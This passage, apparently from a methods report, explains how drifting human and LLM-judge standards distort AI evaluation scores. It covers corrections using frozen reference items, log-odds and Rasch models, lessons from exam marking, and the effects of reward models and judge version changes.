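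Such an experiment would have to be much larger if the effect builds up slowly. If a month with the stronger model raised rejections from 17% to 19%, roughly a month's drift on Arena, researchers would need about 5,800 independent judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because judgments from the same person tend to be similar. Even a clear result would not establish how much of the past drift came from exposure, because the experiment would not measure how much raters in 2023 and 2024 had used better models.

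### Raters who leave and people who have never used AI

A long panel loses members, and those who leave may be the ones whose standards are changing. Suppose half of 100 raters become 10 points stricter over a year and the other half do not change, so strictness rises by 5 points on average. If 40% of the stricter raters and 80% of the others stay, the remaining 60 show an average rise of only 3.3 points. Comparing each person's verdicts with their own earlier ones does not correct this, because those who left have no later verdicts to compare. Paying raters to stay may help, and so may asking those who leave to rate the saved outputs one last time.

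It is also becoming harder to find people with no experience of AI. Such people could show how a rater judges a saved output before good chatbots have influenced their expectations. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026:

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Do not use chatbots | Do not read AI summaries in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 34% | 20% |
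| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 24% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 58% | 31% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 77% | 47% |

People who don't use chatbots may still encounter AI elsewhere. Among adults under 30, at most 27% avoided both chatbots and AI summaries, counting the 7% who were unsure whether they read summaries. Some non-users may also have tried a chatbot once and given it up.

Age and experience are closely linked in these figures. If a company recruits chatbot users and non-users from the general public without regard to age, the non-users will be much older on average, and an effect of age could look like an effect of experience. The company should compare users with non-users of the same age, so it needs to find young people who don't use chatbots and older people who use them often.

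The remaining non-users may also be unusual for their age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT in 2023 and 61% in 2026, although the question's wording changed in between. In 2023, a typical 25-year-old had never used it. A 25-year-old non-user in 2026 was more likely to have a reason for avoiding it, such as distrust or lack of interest, that could also affect how they judge its answers. First-time raters recruited in 2030 will therefore be a poor substitute for those of 2023, and a company that wants inexperienced people's judgments of today's models has to collect them soon.

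## Correcting for drift with frozen reference items

A company can compare today's raters with the inexperienced raters of 2023 by showing today's raters the outputs that people judged then. A *reference item*, or anchor, is an output that raters judge in every round to reveal rater drift. It can be a saved answer or a fresh answer from a frozen model. The company can estimate drift from the change in the reference items' scores and remove it from the scores of its new models.

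### Subtracting the drift

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the reference items, and have raters judge them in the first round together with the models under test.
2. In every later round, mix the references in among the new outputs, unlabeled and in random order, so that each rater judges some of both.
3. Calculate how far the references' average score has moved since the first round.
4. Subtract that movement from the new outputs' scores.
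5. Report the raw and corrected scores side by side.

Suppose raters approved of 60% of a model's answers last year and approve of 62% of its successor's answers this year, while approval of the frozen reference items fell from 70% to 61% over the same period.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test, raw | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| References | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Model under test, corrected | 60% | 71% | +11 |

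The successor gained two points while unchanged answers lost nine, so the corrected gain is $(62 - 60) - (61 - 70) = 11$ points. By last year's standard, raters would have approved of about 71% of the successor's answers.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the raw score alongside the corrected one, because a measure of current satisfaction should reflect any real rise in what users need. A company can use the 62% to see how many customers are unhappy and the 11 points to judge whether its engineers improved the model. The correction also removes the effect of any improvement in the raters' judgment. If they have learned to spot invented references since last year, the 71% estimates how less careful raters would have scored the model.

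### How many ratings the references need

The corrected gain combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. With $n$ independent ratings behind each average, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + p_3(1-p_3) + p_4(1-p_4)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four approval rates. With 400 ratings each, it comes to 4.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of a little under 10. The true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points.

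About half of that uncertainty comes from the references. If the company collected only 100 reference ratings in each round, the margin would grow to about 15 points. With 4,000, it would shrink to about 7. More would hardly help, because the ratings of the two models would then be the main source of error. For a single comparison, the company therefore needs about as many ratings of the references as of the models.

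A company that tests ten models can use one set of references for all of them, which spreads the cost. But any error in the estimated drift moves all ten corrected scores by the same amount, which would distort comparisons with last year's scores but not comparisons among this year's models.

These margins assume independent ratings. If some raters supply many of the ratings, it helps to have each rater judge both reference items and new outputs. An unusually strict rater then lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the effect.

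### Scores near 0% or 100%

Subtracting percentages can give impossible answers. If raters had approved of 95% of the successor's answers, adding back nine points would give 104%.

The threshold model suggests a better scale. Suppose the chance $p$ that a rater accepts an output depends on how far its quality $q$ lies above the rater's threshold $r$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q - r)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = q - r$$

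The left side of the second equation is the *log-odds* of acceptance. If the threshold rises by 0.4, the log-odds fall by 0.4 for every output. The acceptance percentages fall by different amounts, with the largest drops near 50%.

In the example, the references' log-odds fell from 0.85 to 0.45, a drift of 0.40. Adding 0.40 to the successor's log-odds gives 70.9%, almost the same as simple subtraction. The two methods differ more near 0% and 100%. The log-odds correction changes a raw score of 95% to 96.6%, while subtraction gives 104%. If a safety team's raters used to flag 30% of the references and now flag 39%, the drift is again 0.40. A model's raw violation rate of 2% then becomes 1.4%, while subtraction gives −7%.

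A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. References that every rater accepts are therefore useless on this scale.

### The test on Arena's votes

Chen and colleagues tried this kind of correction on Arena's log, where frozen models had been kept in the comparisons for other reasons and could serve as references. They used the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how rejections changed from month to month using only pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted these month effects from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

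The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, so the other models' votes removed about 86% of the drift. The remaining drift would still add up to more than two points in a year.

The method assumes that a change in judging alone would shift the references and the models under test by the same amount. On Arena this was mostly but not entirely true. After the correction, three of the 18 models kept a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend. Chance alone would produce about one significant trend among 18 models at the usual 5% level, so some models probably did drift differently from the rest, and the correction can be wrong for an individual model even if it works well on average.

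The test also used month effects from the same months as the votes it corrected. It shows that drift measured on some models carries over to others, but not that drift measured in one year predicts drift in the next. A company therefore has to collect new ratings of the references in every round, rather than work out a yearly rate once and keep subtracting it.

The correction also removes the effect of any general change in the prompts. This helps when comparing models, because a new model shouldn't be rated lower for getting harder prompts. Chen and colleagues call saved pairs of prompts and answers a stricter anchor because they hold the task fixed as well.

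### Re-scoring old exam papers

Testing organizations have dealt with this problem for decades. If they reuse an essay question, they need to know whether this year's raters are as strict as those who scored it before. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual check, *trend scoring*, in which this year's raters rescore a sample of the old essays and the testers compare the two sets of scores. If the scoring has changed too much, the testers may have to treat the question as a different one or drop it.

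*Equating a Mixed-Format Test* (Liao et al.), a study from the testing organization ETS, compared ways of linking two versions of a test that combined multiple-choice and written questions. Linking through the written answers without re-scoring them produced large errors. Linking through the multiple-choice questions alone did better for most test takers but still left an error of more than half a point. Having one person re-score each old answer worked about as well as having two, which suggests that a company on a fixed budget might do better to rate more reference items once than to rate fewer twice.

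The way the testers select the old essays can make raters seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose raters pass 800 of 1,000 essays and fail 200. A second group with the same standard then reads all 1,000. Because judgments vary, it fails 80 of the essays that had passed and passes 80 of those that had failed, so the total is still 800. But suppose the testers re-score only 50 essays that passed and 50 that failed. At the same rates, the second group passes 45 of the essays that had passed and 20 of those that had failed. The pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to 65%, as if the raters had become more lenient.

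Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that the standard statistics can be wrong in either direction for this reason. The remedy is to compare essays that started with the same score. In the example, a second reading in the first year would have shown that 90% of passed essays and 40% of failed ones normally pass when reread. Only a departure from those rates is a sign of drift. When Donoghue and Sgammato simulated many kinds of tests, only this approach was effective.

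An AI company would make the same mistake if it chose the answers raters liked best as its reference items, since some of those scored well by luck. It can avoid this by collecting new ratings of the items after choosing them and using those ratings as the baseline.

### A model with a term for each rater's severity

Simple subtraction works when every rater judges a similar mix of outputs. When raters judge different ones, testers often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Its formula, as set out in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, is in slightly simplified form

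$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$$

$P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives person $n$ a score of $k$ on task $i$. The left side compares it with the probability of the next lower score. $B_n$ is the person's ability, $D_i$ is the difficulty of the task, $C_j$ is the rater's severity, and $F_k$ is how hard it is to get from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. To track drift, researchers replace $C_j$ with $C_{jt}$, which gives rater $j$ a separate severity in each period $t$.

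For AI, $B_n$ would be the quality of a model and $D_i$ the difficulty of a prompt. Suppose a model of quality 1.0 answers a prompt of difficulty 0.2, and the rater gives a yes-or-no verdict, so $F_k$ can be zero. A rater with a severity of 0.3 accepts the answer 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). If the rater's severity rises to 0.7, the acceptance rate falls to 52% (log-odds of 0.1).

The Rasch model can estimate rater severity only if the ratings overlap. Suppose one group of raters judges only last year's AI models and another judges only this year's. Adding 1 to the severity of all this year's raters and 1 to the quality of all this year's AI models would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data could not show whether the AI models improved or the raters became more lenient. CRAN's *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, a guide to a software package for fitting the Rasch model, warns that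 the design must connect raters through common items and people, and the package stops if those links are missing. References rated in both years supply the link because their quality does not change.

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, created such links in the Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which is taken by American high school students. Only one reader scores each essay, so readers normally have no essays in common. Before scoring began, a panel of very experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each. The researchers gave copies to the readers during live scoring and recorded when each reader started and finished every packet. They could then link the readers through the benchmarks and look for changes in severity, accuracy and the use of particular scores.

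Many AI labeling projects resemble that exam because each output gets only one rating. Giving every rater a few shared items would make it possible to fit the same model.

### How much trained markers drift

*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, analyzed quality checks on a writing test that 14-year-olds in England took in 2008. Markers repeatedly scored pupils' work that an expert panel had already given "true" marks. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers started an average of 0.4 marks too severe, and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and new markers by half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the experts' marks. Most other changes were not statistically significant.

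The markers knew which scripts were checks, and they could lose their jobs if they did badly on them. They may have drifted differently on unchecked scripts, which is a good reason to hide reference items among ordinary work.

Small average changes can hide larger individual ones. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) also found individual raters unstable in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. The group was steadier when most members returned, and less predictable after a year with many newcomers. A severity estimate from an earlier year is therefore a poor basis for correcting this year's scores, especially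 when the pool of raters has changed.

Organizational changes can also shift the ratings of a whole group. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to a Finnish speaking test with 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees between 2009 and 2019. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient, whereas Arena's voters became stricter. The lead examiner and whether rating was on-site or remote also influenced how people rated. A company that appoints a new head of rating or moves the work online should expect a jump in its scores and have its reference items ready before the change.

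Exam markers seem to drift less than Arena's voters, although the scales differ too much for an exact comparison. Markers have training, written criteria and supervisors, and the essays they read don't get dramatically better every few months. If those differences explain the smaller drift, people paid to rate AI under detailed guidelines may drift more than exam markers but less than Arena's voters.

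### Linking scores through records that don't depend on raters

Sometimes nobody can re-rate the old material under the old standard. Researchers score how countries treat their citizens using yearly reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department, and these scores showed no improvement over 35 years. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argued that conditions had improved and the monitors had become stricter. Political scientist Moore, summarizing the work in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, describes three changes in the monitors' standards: they search harder for abuse, search in more places, and count more kinds of acts as abuse.

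Fariss used records of mass killings as the link between years. His statistical model assumes that these records mean the same thing in every year, but it lets the standard behind the scores based on monitors' reports change. Suppose a country's record of killings is the same in 1985 and 2005, but its score for torture is worse in 2005. If this happens in many countries, the model attributes the worse scores to a stricter standard. When the standard is allowed to change, the model's estimates show that respect for human rights has improved.

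Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that this gives great weight to rare events such as genocide and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. When they replaced the data on common abuses with random numbers, the model still produced similar improving trends, according to their online appendix. PoliSciData's *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality* reports that the improvement disappeared when they gave every type of abuse equal influence. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that if the standard has changed, scores based on the reports will hide real improvements.

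The random numbers show where the trend comes from, but they don't show that it is wrong. In any method that uses references, the references determine the long-term trend, because the standard applied to everything else can change. Giving torture scores equal weight in the trend makes sense only if a given score means the same thing every year, which is the point in dispute. The stronger part of the objection is that killings and torture may not change together. A government that stops massacres might begin to torture prisoners instead, and a model that uses killings as its reference would then show improvement that many citizens had not experienced.

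An AI company could use its own records to link ratings from different times, such as whether generated code passes a fixed set of automatic tests. If a model's pass rate stays at 80% while raters' approval of its code falls, the raters have probably become stricter. But a record like this is a safe link only for ratings of the quality it measures, because a model can keep passing the tests while its code becomes harder to read, and raters would then be right to mark it down.

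Reference items also capture only some of the changes Fariss described. Their scores will fall if raters search harder for faults or count more things as faults. But if a safety team starts examining kinds of conversations it used to ignore, it will find more violations even if it judges the reference items the same way as before.

### Choosing the items

A company can save finished answers, or it can keep a frozen model running and collect new answers from it each year. Saved answers keep the task the same but may become familiar to raters or go out of date. A frozen model can answer this year's prompts, so its answers also reflect changes in what people ask, but someone has to keep running it with the same settings. Using both helps the company estimate how much of a drop in approval comes from the prompts. If approval of saved answers falls by 6 points while approval of a frozen model's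 answers to new prompts falls by 9, about 3 of the 9 points probably come from harder prompts.

The references should vary in quality, with many near the border between acceptable and unacceptable, because verdicts on those items change first when a standard moves. They should also cover the range of the models under test. As AI improves, ratings of the old references will fall until almost every rater rejects them, and they can no longer be used to detect further drift. The company then has to add better references, and raters must judge the old and new ones together in at least one round so that ratings of the two sets can be linked.

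Such chains lose precision as they get longer. With 400 ratings in each round, the estimate of drift from one year to the next has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. If a company replaces all its reference items every year, the margin over four years is about 13 points. Keeping some of the original items for as long as they remain useful avoids part of this loss.

Raters who have seen a reference item before may repeat their old verdict from memory, which would hide drift, or judge the item less harshly, as people did with familiar reports of wrongdoing. Using a large set and showing each rater only a few items, none of them twice, reduces both problems. The company should also keep the items off the internet, where raters could come across them.

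Raters may also recognize an answer as old even if they have never seen it. Early chatbots often mentioned the date when their training ended or repeated stock phrases about being a language model. A rater who notices this may make allowances for the answer's age or dismiss it, and would do neither with a new model's answer. The company can leave such answers out of the reference set. It can also ask raters afterward to guess which answers were old. If they guess much better than chance, they are no longer blind to which items are references.

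Reference answers can also become outdated. An answer that named the right prime minister in 2024 may be wrong in 2026, and a rater who rejects it hasn't become stricter. Answers about arithmetic, grammar or settled history stay correct longer than answers about software versions, prices or law. If an item depends on current facts, the company can tell raters when the answer was written, but it would then have to date new answers too, which would weaken the blinding.

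Adding a block of weak old answers as references can raise the ratings of everything around them, so references should make up the same share of the batch in every round. Even then, using identical references doesn't stop ratings from shifting when the rest of the mix changes. The references' position also matters, because if raters judged all the references first and the new outputs last, tiredness could look like a difference between the two sets. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

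*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of annoying contrasts in research papers, kept some sentences from 2019 papers in its second labeling batch, with the source hidden and the order shuffled. These were new sentences rather than repeats, so the annotators could not remember them from earlier labeling. But the annotators found almost none of the 2019 sentences annoying. Such items can keep the mix of sentences steady, but they would barely show whether the annotators had become more tolerant, because so few could change from annoying to acceptable.

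### When drift is not shared

Scoring can drift differently for different kinds of work. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed relatively stable from one round of testing to the next, while raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. sells scoring services, so it has an interest in finding that drift had little effect. The differences between types of work would still matter to anyone who used drift measured on one type to correct scores on another.

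Suppose raters have become 2 points stricter on mathematical answers and 12 points stricter on personal advice. If a company tested a model that gives personal advice using only mathematical answers as references, the correction would leave 10 points of drift in the score, and the company might believe it had removed all of it. It is safest to have separate references for each important type of task and each type of fault.

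Groups of raters can also drift differently, so the company should estimate the drift within each group and correct that group's scores before weighting them to match a fixed population. This requires enough ratings of the reference items from each group, so a company may have to settle for two or three broad groups.

Drift is harder to correct when raters change their minds about something that only new models do. For example, readers may tire of a phrase or layout that appears in every recent chatbot's answers. They would give new models lower scores for it, but the older references don't contain it, so the references' scores would stay the same. After correction, the readers' fatigue would still look like a decline in the models. Adding references from recent models each year would reveal this kind of drift, but only from the year each reference was added.

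A company can check the assumption of shared drift on its own reference items, as Chen and colleagues did with Arena's models. It can leave out one item or type of task at a time, predict how that item's or task's ratings change from the rest, and measure the error. An item whose ratings change differently from the others may contain an outdated fact, and the company can remove it. The company should set the rule for removal beforehand, since otherwise it could discard whichever items make its new model look worse.

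### Other tools, and what each can do

Chen and colleagues suggest always asking raters which of two answers is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. This reduces the need for correction, because the choices can still rank the models and only the acceptance rates need correcting with the reference items. A company can also have raters compare this year's answers with last year's. This works less well as the gap between the models grows, because once a model wins 98% of comparisons, its win rate can barely rise further.

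Written examples for each point on the scale are meant to prevent drift. A rater who can look at a typical "3" relies less on memory, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which redefining the levels of a rating system counteracted drift. But in the dots experiments, examples shown before the task did not stop people's standards from shifting. Examples can also become outdated. If a company replaces its example of a "5" with a better answer, it has deliberately changed the scale. It should then have raters judge the reference items with both the old and the new examples in the same month, to measure how much the change moved the scores.

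Known-answer items can show that a rater is wrong, whereas a reference item shows only that ratings have changed. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends known-answer items called "validity responses", which experts score in advance and supervisors mix in with the live work. But the answer key depends on the experts, whose own standards may drift if they rewrite it every year.

Supervisors can also use items with known answers to give raters feedback, but there is little evidence that this keeps their standards steady. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001), team leaders on a California exam told raters about drift during the scoring. The raters moved toward the average over five periods, but the planned comparison with a group that received no feedback did not work, so they might have moved without it. When violations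 are rare, feedback can also make raters miss more of them. Once raters have learned the right answer to an item, their ratings of it no longer show how their standards have changed, so a company needs separate items for teaching and for measuring drift.

Hidden repeats, in which the same rater sees an item twice in one round, measure inconsistency. Suppose raters change their verdict on 20% of these repeats within a week. If they also change it on 20% of the references after a year, and as many verdicts move from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" as the other way, their standard has not drifted. Only an imbalance between the two directions is evidence of a new standard.

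All these checks work better when a company analyzes each rater's results separately. In a collection of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. The researchers picked out these nine afterward, so chance may account for some of the falls. They also built a system that uses a person's recent accuracy to decide whether to send the next case to that person or leave it to the machine. In tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real annotators, it made better decisions than systems that treated each person's accuracy as fixed.

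## Automatic judges and trained models built on old ratings

Collecting human ratings in every round is slow and expensive, so developers often train software to predict them instead. A *reward model* learns from past ratings to score answers, and a developer uses its scores to train a chatbot. An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of a person. If people's standards change, this software keeps applying the old ones until someone updates it.

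An LLM judge can depend on old ratings even if nobody trained it on them. Researchers usually validate a judge by checking that its scores correlate with human ratings in an existing dataset. They often use SummEval, a set of rated news summaries published in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) warns that the human ratings in such datasets may be inconsistent. SummEval's raters also compared five summaries at a time, while researchers have asked LLM judges to rate one or two, sometimes on a different scale or with a different definition of fluency. A judge validated on SummEval has therefore matched how people rated summaries several years ago, in a different kind of test.

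### Acceptance labels and paired preferences

Suppose raters in 2023 have an acceptance threshold $r$ of 5 and label each answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Their labels depend only on $q - r$, the gap between an answer's quality and their threshold, so the predictions of a reward model trained on those labels reflect the threshold as well as the quality. Under the log-odds version of the threshold model, the reward model predicts that raters will accept an answer of quality 6 about 73% of the time. If their threshold later rises to 7, they will accept that answer only about 27% of the time, but the reward model will still predict 73%.

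Paired preferences don't have this problem. The chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A is

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_B - r) - (q_A - r)]}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_B - q_A)}}$$

A rater's threshold for acceptable quality doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer. If A has quality 6 and B has quality 7, raters choose B 73% of the time whether their threshold is 5 or 7. Acceptance labels should therefore become outdated faster than preferences. Arena's votes are consistent with this, since rejections of unchanged models kept rising in 2024 while the stronger model's share of wins held steady.

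An old threshold also makes it harder to tell good models apart. With a threshold of 5, the predicted acceptance rates for answers of quality 9 and 10 are 98% and 99%, compared with 50% and 73% with a threshold of 9. A developer who relies on the old labels may conclude that little is left to improve.

Ratings become outdated when people change their minds about what makes an answer good. Suppose raters add an answer's score for style to its score for accuracy. Answer A gets 8 for style and 4 for accuracy, while answer B gets 5 and 6, so A wins by 12 to 11. After some bad experiences with invented facts, the raters start counting accuracy double, and B wins by 17 to 16. A reward model trained on the earlier choices would still score A higher, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to put style before accuracy.

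### Research ideas rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether tuning a system to people's ratings still helps when they rate its output again later. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper in the researcher's field and appeared both times, though the researchers did not know an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

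For each researcher, GPT-4o produced 100 candidate ideas and an LLM judge picked six. In the first round, the judge combined the eight qualities using weights that Zhang and colleagues had chosen. They then adjusted the judge to match the human ratings from that round, and it picked six ideas from the same 100 for the second round.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning the system to a single round of ratings produced no lasting improvement. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference between rounds became −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

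The study was too small to establish this. The interval includes the full 0.29 points, so the tuning may have worked as well as the raw scores suggest. The rise in the repeated idea's score was not statistically significant either (interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual scores were so noisy that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be good evidence that their opinion had changed. The study would have needed roughly 550 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.29 points, or fewer if each had rated several repeated ideas.

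The tuned system also had limited room to show an improvement because, on average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, still indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues tuned the judge to faculty ratings, but two thirds of the people who completed both rounds were not faculty and may have had different tastes.

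The shift was toward leniency, whereas Arena's voters became stricter. Three weeks is probably too short for progress in AI to raise anyone's standards, and familiarity with the survey or the idea might have raised the scores. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had 24 other researchers rate the same seven ideas twice. Scores rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51, which includes both no change and a rise of 0.44.

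Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each of the eight qualities counted toward the overall score. If those weights are stable, a ranking learned from the first round should stay accurate longer than the scores. The study's most useful lesson is the value of repeating an idea, because without the repeat, Zhang and colleagues would have seen a gain of 0.29 points and had no reason to doubt it.

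### A frozen judge as a fixed ruler

If the same frozen version of an LLM judge scores every year's outputs under the same instructions, changes in human standards, such as those caused by news coverage or experience with better chatbots, can't affect the results. However, LLM judges often give different verdicts on the same output.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three automatic judges three times each with identical prompts. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source in one task and chose the better of two chatbot conversations in another. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and its accuracy against human labels on the summaries.

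| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Taking the majority verdict improved every judge's accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning off random sampling, which makes a judge's verdicts identical across runs, lowers accuracy, but by no more than the normal variation between runs.

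Inconsistency of this kind is a smaller problem than drift. A judge's random errors largely average out over thousands of outputs if they are equally common every year, but errors that become more common as the outputs change do not.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, looked for errors of that second kind. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem. Some judges learned from answers by older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others from answers by newer or larger models, which solved about 45%. A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer whichever one came first. These are the results for the judge that gained most from newer training data:

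| Ministral-8B judge | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |

Singh and colleagues trained judges on older answers, using every combination of three base models and three training methods. All nine judges did worse on newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained judges also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, probably because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the judges' training had gone out of date.

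The effect of retraining is better evidence. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also remained usable on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges trained on those answers. A correct answer in mathematics stays correct, so the older judges became outdated without any change in human standards. A judge of essays or advice could become outdated both because the answers change and because human standards change.

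### When a new version replaces the judge

A company can keep using a judge with public weights indefinitely, but it can use a commercial judge only until the provider retires it. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, to test whether successive versions apply the same standard.

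Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5, given the same papers and instructions, recommended accepting 10%. On 60 papers, the rate fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In both comparisons, the newer model accepted no paper that the older one had rejected. Variation between runs can't explain gaps this large, because rerunning the same version on a smaller sample changed at most five of 24 verdicts. Even when Guo told the two Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of that smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

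The two Opus versions agreed much more closely on which papers were best. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If each version accepts the top 30% of its own ranking, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their original ratings. But a rule that always accepts 30% can't show whether this year's papers are better than last year's.

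To find out why Opus had become stricter, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining critiques. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points. The newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's.

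Much of the change therefore resembles a human rater searching more carefully for faults, rather than judging the same faults more harshly. The newer verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since a reviewer can list many real but minor faults and reject a good paper. Human reviewers recommended acceptance in about 30% of their reviews of similar samples, a rate between those of the two Opus versions. Guo has registered a plan to test the models against the conference's decisions, which are due on December 16, 2026.

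A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that severity in essay scoring changed with all five version changes it examined, and that the direction varied even within one model family.

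Rankings also changed in Zhang and Yang's tests. In the three pairs of models with public weights, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when a new version replaced the old one. Some of this was run-to-run variation, which also occurs within a single version. Changing versions added 12 to 35 percentage points to that variation.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item $x$ as

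$$s(x) = g(w \cdot z(x) + b)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of each quality, $w$ is the weight each quality gets, $b$ shifts every item equally, and $g$ converts the total into a score. A new version can change any of these, and each change needs a different response.

| What the new version changes | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $b$, the overall level | Scores move but the order stays the same | Convert the scores using reference items |
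| $w$, the weights | Items change places | Rescore the old items or keep the old judge |
| $g$, the conversion to a score | Almost everything gets the same score | Do not use the new judge |

They recommend checking for these changes with about 200 test ratings before switching judges. A small test may reveal the kind of change without measuring its size well. The shift between the two GPT versions was 0.45 standard deviations on 48 reference items, but 0.73 on the larger set of proposals.

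Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's peculiarities. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate how much generative AI could help with the tasks in British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, although the models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.74 to 0.92. Averaging the nine models' task ratings raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging can't remove a bias that all nine share, and the average may shift when a provider retires one of the models.

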